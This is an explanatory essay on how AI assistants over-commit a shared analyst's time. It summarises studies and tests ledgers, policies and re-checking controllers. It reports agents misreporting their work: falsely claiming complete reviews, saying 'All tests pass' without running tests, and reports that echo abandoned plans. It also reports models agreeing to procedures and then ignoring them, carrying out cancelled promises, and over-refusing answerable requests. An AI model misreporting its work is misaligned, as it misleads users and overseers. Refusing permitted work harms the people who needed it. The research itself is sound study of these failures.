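To test this directly, researchers would first have to make sure the assistant knows about the conflict, for instance by having it add up the hours at the start of the session. Ben could then write about something else, such as which file format to use, and the researchers would check whether the reply mentions his deadline. They would also need to run the same exchange in a week when all the work fits, to catch an assistant that warns everyone regardless.

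### Reports that claim too much

A false report can leave Ben unaware of the problem even after his deadline. Suppose the assistant sends him a file on Wednesday evening and says the analysis is complete, but it covers only half of his data. Because he received a file, he has no reason to suspect a problem, and he may not discover the gap until Thursday, halfway through his client's report.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and their co-workers measured how often agents make such claims. They asked 12 models to review collections of files in five settings, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had done it. All the files together fit in each model's context, so every review was possible, and there was no deadline. A program checked which files each agent had read, leniently counting a file as read if the agent had seen a single line found nowhere else. Claude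 Opus 4.8 then compared each final report with the program's results.

In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The table shows what agents reported in those incomplete runs, for five of the models and for all 12 together.

| Model | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
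| Grok-4.6 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| All 12 models | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Altogether, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews misled the reader. Grok mostly didn't mention the gap, while Opus either admitted it or denied it. Ben would be better off with an omission than with a false claim of completeness, because he might still ask whether anything was missing.

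The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. When the instructions required agents to hand parts of the work to subagents, they covered more files, but between 83% and 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

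Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, but they did not test this. They note that OpenAI had trained an earlier model, o3, on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, to try to stop it from making false claims. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work, because the researchers built the tasks to make thorough reading difficult and found that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

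Work can also be finished but not delivered. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it classified overstated success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to a different branch from the one the requester was using. An analysis saved in a folder that Ben can't open would be similar.

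Reports of real work are also short. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their action logs in 5,115 coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, a typical report made four claims, and the average report referred to 9.4% of the actions. That isn't alarming in itself, since few people want to read about every file an agent opened.

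A second result is more troubling for anyone waiting on a date: the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log of its actions (the rank correlation was 0.55). When an agent had followed its plan, its report matched the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found this by sorting planned, performed and reported actions into six types, such as reading and writing, and comparing their order in 2,327 sessions. If the assistant planned to deliver Ben's analysis on Wednesday and the analyst then spent Tuesday on other work, the report could still give Wednesday as the delivery date. The study compared only the order of actions, so it doesn't show that the reports were false.

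The two researchers also tried to count false claims, but their method didn't work. A language model judged that the log supported 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a human reader accepted only 36%. They therefore draw no conclusion about how common false claims are. One claim the human reader rejected was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched through the test files but never run them.

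A wrong report can also cause the next over-commitment. Suppose Dana writes at 10:00 on Tuesday instead of Monday. The analyst has 15 hours available until Wednesday evening, with 3 hours left on Ana's task and all 10 of Ben's, so she can take on 2 more. If somebody has already marked Ana's task as done, the assistant will count 5 free hours and accept Dana's 5-hour request. Its arithmetic is right, but because the report is wrong, the analyst has 3 hours more work than she can finish by Wednesday evening.

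### Telling the assistant to warn people

An operator might instruct the assistant to tell people as soon as a deadline is at risk. The assistant will probably agree, but its agreement is weak evidence that it will warn anyone. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether models follow instructions about how to do a task, such as opening each of 50 files separately rather than reading them all with one command.

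Under the default framing, "check these files", six models read none of the files separately in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and then used the shortcut every time. Adding "do NOT batch read" to the prompt made a large difference to most models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini then complied fully, while Llama 3.3 70B read 10% of the files separately and GPT-4o still read none that way. A single correction during the session made the models comply in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it under the default framing.

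The 0% result therefore depends heavily on the wording, and it comes from models that have since been replaced. Compliance also varied with the task. When told to, the models recorded their reasons for each decision 97% of the time but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time, although no shortcut command was available for masking. Shin attributes the difference to what training rewards, because written reasons make an answer look better and masking does not. If that is right, the assistant might follow an instruction to explain delays more readily than one to check for them. Shin did not test this explanation by comparing models trained with different rewards.

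Shin also argues that nobody can reliably detect a broken procedure from the model's text alone. Nine people read only the text, and their majority judgement missed all 15 sessions in which a model had followed the instruction. The mathematical argument assumes that the text carries no information about the relevant part of the behaviour, which may not be true in practice. Language models judging the sessions classified 40–53% correctly on average, compared with about 33% for guessing, so the text seems to have held some clues. Checking the record of the model's tool use was at least 95% accurate. Looking for a message to Ben in that record is therefore a more reliable way for the operator to find out whether the assistant has warned him than asking the assistant.

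## Checks, ledgers and renegotiation

An operator can make over-commitment less likely by having the assistant follow the same procedure for every request:

1. Record each promise, including who is waiting, when the work is due and whether the promise is still open.
2. Estimate how many hours of work remain on it.
3. Before accepting a new request, test it together with all the open promises.
4. If they don't all fit, offer a later date or a smaller task.
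5. Repeat the test whenever a promise, an estimate or the analyst's hours change.
6. If a promise no longer fits, tell the person waiting while they can still do something about it.

Researchers have tested some of these steps, but each experiment covers only one or two of them.

When Dana asks for 5 hours of work by Wednesday evening, the test finds only 2 hours free by then and 4 by Thursday evening. Her task would fit by 10:00 on Friday, but with nothing to spare, so Friday evening is a safer offer. Even if all four tasks took 20% longer than estimated, the analyst would finish them in 39.6 hours, just inside the 40-hour week. (Ben's task would still be late, as it would be without Dana's.)

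If Dana needs something by Wednesday, the assistant can offer to deliver 2 hours' worth of the work that evening and the other 3 hours' worth on Friday. The work due by Wednesday evening then comes to exactly 24 hours, so any overrun will make somebody late. If the analyst does Ben's task before Dana's first instalment, a small overrun delays only Dana, and the assistant can warn her when it makes the offer.

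A program should run the test, because a model may have the right rule and not apply it, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in its simulated startup. *LeaseGuard* (2026) describes such a program, called a broker, for agents that share computer resources such as files and processes. The broker examines each action after the agent chooses it and before it runs. If another task already holds the resource, the broker checks that that task is still healthy and works out how the new action would affect it. It allows harmless actions, limits those that would slow the other task down, and blocks destructive ones unless the agent has a valid override. A blocked agent receives an alternative, an instruction to wait, or notice that it needs an override. For Dana's request, the equivalents would be offering Friday, waiting for Ben to say whether he can move, and asking someone with authority over the analyst's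 week.

### Keeping track of what is still owed

The test gives the wrong answer if the list of open promises is wrong. Wei and colleagues studied this problem in 1,440 simulated office chats. In each one, a team member asks the assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a meeting room when the agenda is final. The assistant promises to do it, and a later message may cancel the request. The researchers wrote the assistant's promise themselves and kept it the same in every version of a task.

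The chats cover 15 situations, which differ in who sends that message and how. The sender may be the creditor, a colleague the creditor has named to decide, another colleague, a manager or a bot. The message may be a direct cancellation, a hint, a second-hand report or a claim that the action is impossible. Wei and colleagues tested each situation with eight kinds of task in three wordings, with one or twenty further steps before the condition came true, and with or without a written policy on who may cancel. They used a quarter of the chats to tune their prompts and reported results for the other 1,080.

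An agent can wrongly drop a promise because someone without the authority to cancel it said to, which the researchers call unauthorized release, or carry out a promise that the creditor has already cancelled, which they call override. An agent could avoid unauthorized release by never dropping a promise, or avoid override by always dropping it, so a fair test has to measure both.

Some promises disappeared although nobody had cancelled them. Without a policy, this happened in 64% of runs for Llama 3.1 8B, 36% for gpt-6-luna, 31% for Qwen3.8-27B, 17% for gpt-6.1-sol, and 8% each for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B. Forgetting doesn't explain all of these cases. One task called for posting an announcement but didn't include the text. gpt-6.1-sol asked for the text, never received it, and so never posted the announcement. Without that task, gpt-6.1-sol's rate falls to 0%, but Llama's is still 57%.

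The smaller models often carried out promises that had been cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B carried out 67% of the promises that the creditor or a named colleague had released, and Gemma carried out 53%. Typically, the model acknowledged the cancellation but acted anyway when the condition came true a few turns later. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol rarely did this, but they obeyed almost anyone who cancelled directly. When a manager cancelled directly, they dropped the promise in 97% and 100% of runs, respectively. When the creditor cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all, five of the six models followed the colleague in at least 67% of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%.

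The larger models were much more likely to check with the creditor when given a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise. The policy did little to stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises, and gpt-6-luna carried them out more often with the policy (49%) than without it (21%).

Telling the agent whom it had made the promise to could also do harm. When a note with this information was added to every turn, Gemma's override rate rose from 53% to 74% and gpt-6-luna's from 21% to 37%. The note still described the promise as open after the creditor had cancelled it. Once the note also recorded cancellations, the rates fell to 32% and 3%, so an outdated record of promises may be worse than no record.

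### A ledger that the agent writes

In these tests, the researchers supplied correct notes, which a working assistant would not have, so they gave five of the models tools to keep their own commitment ledger. The agent could add a promise or change its status, and it saw the whole ledger after every message. The researchers left out gpt-6.1-sol because it had carried out no cancelled promises.

The table shows how often the models carried out cancelled promises without the policy, and how often they handled a chat entirely correctly. To count as correct, an agent sometimes also had to tell the creditor that it had dropped the promise.

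| Model | Cancelled promises carried out, no ledger | With ledger | Correct, neither aid | Correct, policy only | Correct, ledger only | Correct, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6% | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 0% | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% | 4% | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 24% | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 0% | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

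The ledger almost eliminated override in four of the five models, though Qwen3.8-27B showed little override without it. Llama recorded nearly all the cancellations but often did not follow its own entries.

The ledger alone barely improved accuracy for most models, because they also recorded cancellations from people who had no right to cancel. This happened in 42% of such runs for gpt-6-luna and 85% for Llama. The agents then acted on those entries and wrongly dropped more promises than they did without the ledger. Adding the policy cut the false entries to 0% for gpt-6-luna and 1% for Qwen3.8-27B, but only to 68% for Llama. All five models did better with both aids than with the policy alone, but only gpt-6-luna's improvement, from 49% to 83%, is large enough to confidently rule out chance.

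The same study gives some evidence on whether agents report a dropped promise. When a colleague named by the creditor cancelled the promise, the assistant was right to stop, but the creditor might not know. Without a policy, the models told the creditor in at most 19% of these cases. When the written policy asked them to, the rate rose to 88% for gpt-6.1-sol and 71% for Gemma, but only to 16% for Qwen3.5-9B. These figures are approximate because the language model that judged the messages agreed only moderately with a human reader (kappa 0.64). An instruction to warn people can therefore work with some models, but reporting somebody else's cancellation is probably easier than telling Ben that the assistant has promised too much.

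### Why the ledger also needs the hours

Each agent in this study had one promise, which it could have kept. A ledger like this one could list all four of the analyst's promises as open, with the right names and dates, even though the work due by Wednesday evening exceeded the analyst's free time by 3 hours. The ledger would show the conflict only if it also recorded the hours of work left on each promise and the hours the analyst has free.

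Mistakes in the ledger can also make the test give the wrong result. Suppose a colleague says that Ben no longer needs his analysis, and the assistant marks the promise as released without asking Ben. The work due by Wednesday evening, including Dana's, then appears to total 17 hours, so the assistant accepts her request. Ben still expects his 10 hours of work, so the analyst is over-committed. If Ben really has cancelled but his entry stays open, the assistant will turn Dana away even though the analyst has time for her.

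### Remembering at the right moment

A ledger also has to remind the agent of a promise when the agent can act on it. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PRO-MEMORY that does this. It stores each thing the agent means to do as a separate "intention", with a goal, any condition for acting, and links to its source messages. When a new message arrives, the system rereads the messages linked to the intentions that may be affected, then decides whether the agent should act, look up a missing fact or wait. The system removes a one-off intention once the agent has acted on it, and removes any intention that the user withdraws.

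In one test, a user asks the agent to call an insurance desk at a set time and later cancels the request. PRO-MEMORY makes no call. A-Mem, a memory system that retrieves notes related to the current message, suggests the call before it is due and again after the user cancels.

Bei and colleagues compared PRO-MEMORY with six other memory systems and an agent without memory. RWM was the strongest rival on PM-Bench, the simulated week of delayed tasks. It uses a separate agent to decide when to give reminders. The table shows the F1 scores.

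| Model | No memory | RWM | PRO-MEMORY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 64.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 69.1% | 70.1% |

In the two Claude runs, PRO-MEMORY also learned from the scorer's feedback after each simulated day. An office assistant would seldom receive feedback this complete. In the GPT-4o run on PM-Bench, which didn't include this feedback, PRO-MEMORY led RWM by less than one point. The evidence is therefore stronger for PRO-MEMORY's large gain over having no memory than for its gain over RWM.

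Removing the links to the original messages lowered Haiku's score by 8.5 points and more than doubled its false alarms. Discarding all pending intentions whenever something new happened lowered each Claude model's score by about 2 points. That drop is surprisingly small for a test of memory, but PM-Bench keeps the open tasks on a menu, which probably makes up for much of what the agent loses.

PRO-MEMORY could remind the assistant of its promises to Ben and Dana without revealing that they conflict, because it doesn't check whether promises are compatible. Bei and colleagues leave intentions that depend on each other to future work. An operator would also need to change their rule for removing an intention before using it for promises. If the assistant sends the analyst a ticket for Ben's task, the assistant has acted, but Ben's entry should stay open until he receives the analysis.

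### What happens when nothing fits

A check should also lead to a useful reply when it finds no acceptable answer. In *Recall Isn't Enough*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied empty commitments, tested a system designed to do this. Their "commitments" are pieces of advice that must respect limits the user has confirmed, and they don't involve deadlines. In one case, a user is considering a move for a new job but has ruled out new unsecured debt and wants to protect a weekly caregiving duty.

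The system first selects a limited set of facts from the user's history, favouring required facts, rare but decisive ones, and obligations that follow from earlier choices. The model then proposes answers in a fixed format, and a validator ranks them first by whether they break a limit, then by whether they lack evidence, and last by usefulness, so usefulness can't make up for a broken limit. If no answer passes, the system asks for the missing fact, declines, or explains the conflict and asks whether the user wants to change the limit. Asking Dana whether Friday would do is an example of the last option.

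The main comparison tested MiniMax-M2.7 on 360 invented cases. Given the user's whole history, it answered 78% of them, but 13% of its answers broke a limit and 45% neglected an obligation that followed from an earlier choice. With the selector and the validator, it answered 50% and made none of the errors that the researchers measured. Across three models, this combination answered between 49% and 60% of cases. When the researchers applied the same validator to answers based on the whole history or a long extract from it, without first selecting the right facts, the errors also disappeared, but only 0.3% to 9.2% of cases still received an answer.

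A reference system that received the correct evidence answered only 220 cases (61%), because the others called for a question, a refusal or a change of limits. The selector and validator together answered 180, so they left at least 40 answerable cases unanswered. By this measure, their over-refusal rate was at least 18%.

The zero-error result covers only limits that the system had turned into rules it could check. The system used 1.2% of the other relevant facts in view, compared with 53% for the model that read the whole history. An acceptance check has the same limitation. If the calendar doesn't show that the analyst leaves at noon on Thursday, the check will approve tasks that need her that afternoon.

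### Testing again when the facts change

A promise that was feasible when an agent made it may later stop being feasible. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem for approvals. An insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior colleague, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the agent should no longer act on it.

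The proposed controller saves every fact a decision relied on. If one of those facts changes, the controller withdraws its permission and makes the decision again. It also checks once more just before the action. Changing the fact back doesn't restore the old permission. The same rule makes sense for the analyst, because the assistant may have promised her time to somebody else while an estimate was temporarily lower.

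Bhadane and colleagues ran the controller through 42 scripted cases. It caught 15 approvals that had become invalid, stopping 14 of the approved actions in advance and compensating for one that had already happened. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so it could not have caught any of them. The result shows the design works as specified on those cases, but the researchers do not claim it would do better than other systems in real use.

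Suppose Dana has accepted Friday evening. At 13:00 on Tuesday, when Ana's task should be finished, the analyst says she needs another 3 hours. The assistant repeats the test. Ana's analysis will still be on time, but 13 hours of work are now due by Wednesday evening and only 12 hours remain. Chen's and Dana's deadlines can still be met.

Asking Chen or Dana to wait would not help, because none of their work is due by Wednesday. Only Ana and Ben can free up time, by accepting a later deadline or asking for an hour less work. The assistant asks Ben whether 10:00 on Thursday would work. His client's report takes 6 hours and is due at 17:00, so he can agree and still finish at 16:00.

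Recording where each estimate came from helps an assistant identify which promises to re-examine when a source turns out to be unreliable. *TRACE* (2026) separates checking whether a plan is possible from recording the reasons behind it. In its example, a planner proposes two rescue boats and a drone flight during a flood. All three proposals pass a program's checks that the boats exist, have enough room and have a declared deadline. But the record behind the northern boat shows that the prediction of success comes from a model operating outside its known conditions, so the system can withdraw that plan and keep the other two. Similarly, a test that accepts "5 hours" for Dana's task doesn't show whether the analyst gave that figure or the assistant guessed it, but the ledger can record which.

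### How strict to be

The main argument for a strict check is that an early refusal usually does less harm than a late failure, because the person turned away still has time to find another analyst. A strict check need not lead to low earnings either. The fixed rules in the simulated rental shop never allowed a booking that they predicted would cause a shortage, and they still earned more than several of the language models.

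However, the check relies on estimates, and cautious ones lead the assistant to refuse work that would have fitted. Suppose the assistant adds 10% to every estimate. Ana's and Ben's tasks then come to 24.2 hours, so it refuses Ben's Wednesday deadline, although the analyst would have finished by hour 22 if the original estimates were right. Ben may hardly notice the difference if the assistant offers him 9:15 on Thursday instead, but if it only says no, he loses an analysis that the analyst had time to do.

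A better margin would come from the analyst's own record. If the ledger stores both the estimated and actual hours for each task, the operator can see whether the analyst usually runs over and by how much. This margin is also fairer than a blanket reserve, because tasks with a history of overruns get more room than routine ones.

Plans also change after a refusal. If Ben cancels on Tuesday morning before the analyst has started his task, the analyst has time to finish Dana's work by Wednesday evening. An assistant that refused Dana on Monday and kept no record of her request can't offer her that time. A waiting list would let it do so, provided that something restarts the assistant when Ben cancels.

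The assistant could also make a provisional promise, telling Dana that she will have her analysis by Friday evening, or by Wednesday evening if the analyst finishes Ana's task by 10:00 on Tuesday. Finishing by then would leave 15 hours for Ben's 10 hours of work and Dana's 5. The ledger lists only the Friday date as firm, and Dana knows when she will find out whether the earlier date holds. If the assistant said only "I'll try for Wednesday", she might not find out until the deadline. Provisional promises also need their own check, because an assistant that makes the same offer to two people has promised the same 3 hours twice.

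The capability card that Tang and colleagues tested made small models decline many reminders they could have set, so an operator should count needless refusals as well as broken promises. Each month, the operator could compare the refused requests with the hours the analyst actually worked and count how many would have fitted.

### Who chooses which promise to break

When the promises no longer fit and nobody agrees to wait, an agent might try to choose as its user would. *PEARL* trains a model to do this for overlapping meetings. Its benchmark, CalConflictBench, covers a year for each of ten invented people, such as a chief executive and a doctoral student. The agent makes 104 decisions per person. Each time, it must accept exactly one of up to five clashing events and then learns whether it chose correctly. The right answers follow from priorities that the agent can't see and has to infer.

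Random guessing among five events would be wrong 80% of the time. GPT-5 was wrong 35% of the time and improved little over the simulated year. The researchers then gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a "Strategy Hub", a short list for recording what it learned, such as whose meetings come first. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding valid answers, correct choices, a sensible ranking of the events and use of the list. As the year went on, they shifted weight from the reward for using the list to the reward for ranking.

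| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average error |
|---|---|
| No training | 45% |
| Strategy Hub, no training | 41% |
| Trained to imitate correct decisions | 27% |
| PEARL | 12% |

PEARL's error rate was also 76% lower in the last quarter of the year than in the first, so it was learning each person's priorities. The list alone helped little, like the ledger without a policy. But the same program generated the training and test calendars, and its rules leave out the bad days and private reasons that real people have.

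The benchmark also scores only what the calendar's owner wants. That is reasonable for choosing among new invitations, since declining one breaks no promise. It is less suitable for deciding whether to break a promise to Ana, Ben or Dana, because each has relied on the assistant's word and the score omits the harm to them.

Another approach is to drop tasks that can no longer meet their deadlines. In *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), a language model helps manage servers that process data for self-driving vehicles. It can drop low-priority tasks that provably cannot finish in time, which frees capacity sooner than waiting for them to fail. This wrongs nobody, because those tasks are only offered best-effort service. If Chen's charts can no longer be ready for his meeting, the analyst may likewise be right to stop working on them. The assistant still has to ask Chen, because he might want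 them afterwards.

The assistant should therefore first ask the people whose dates cause the shortage whether they can wait. If one of them agrees, the assistant breaks no promise. If nobody agrees, the company should already have decided who makes the choice, or by what rule. Serving people in the order they asked protects those who have relied on a promise longest, but it puts a trivial early request ahead of an urgent late one. Letting people say how urgent their work is encourages them to exaggerate. A manager can consider circumstances the rules don't cover, but may take a day to answer. A manager without the authority to release the company from its promise to Ben can decide only what the analyst works on. The company still owes Ben his analysis, and the assistant should tell him the same day when to expect it.
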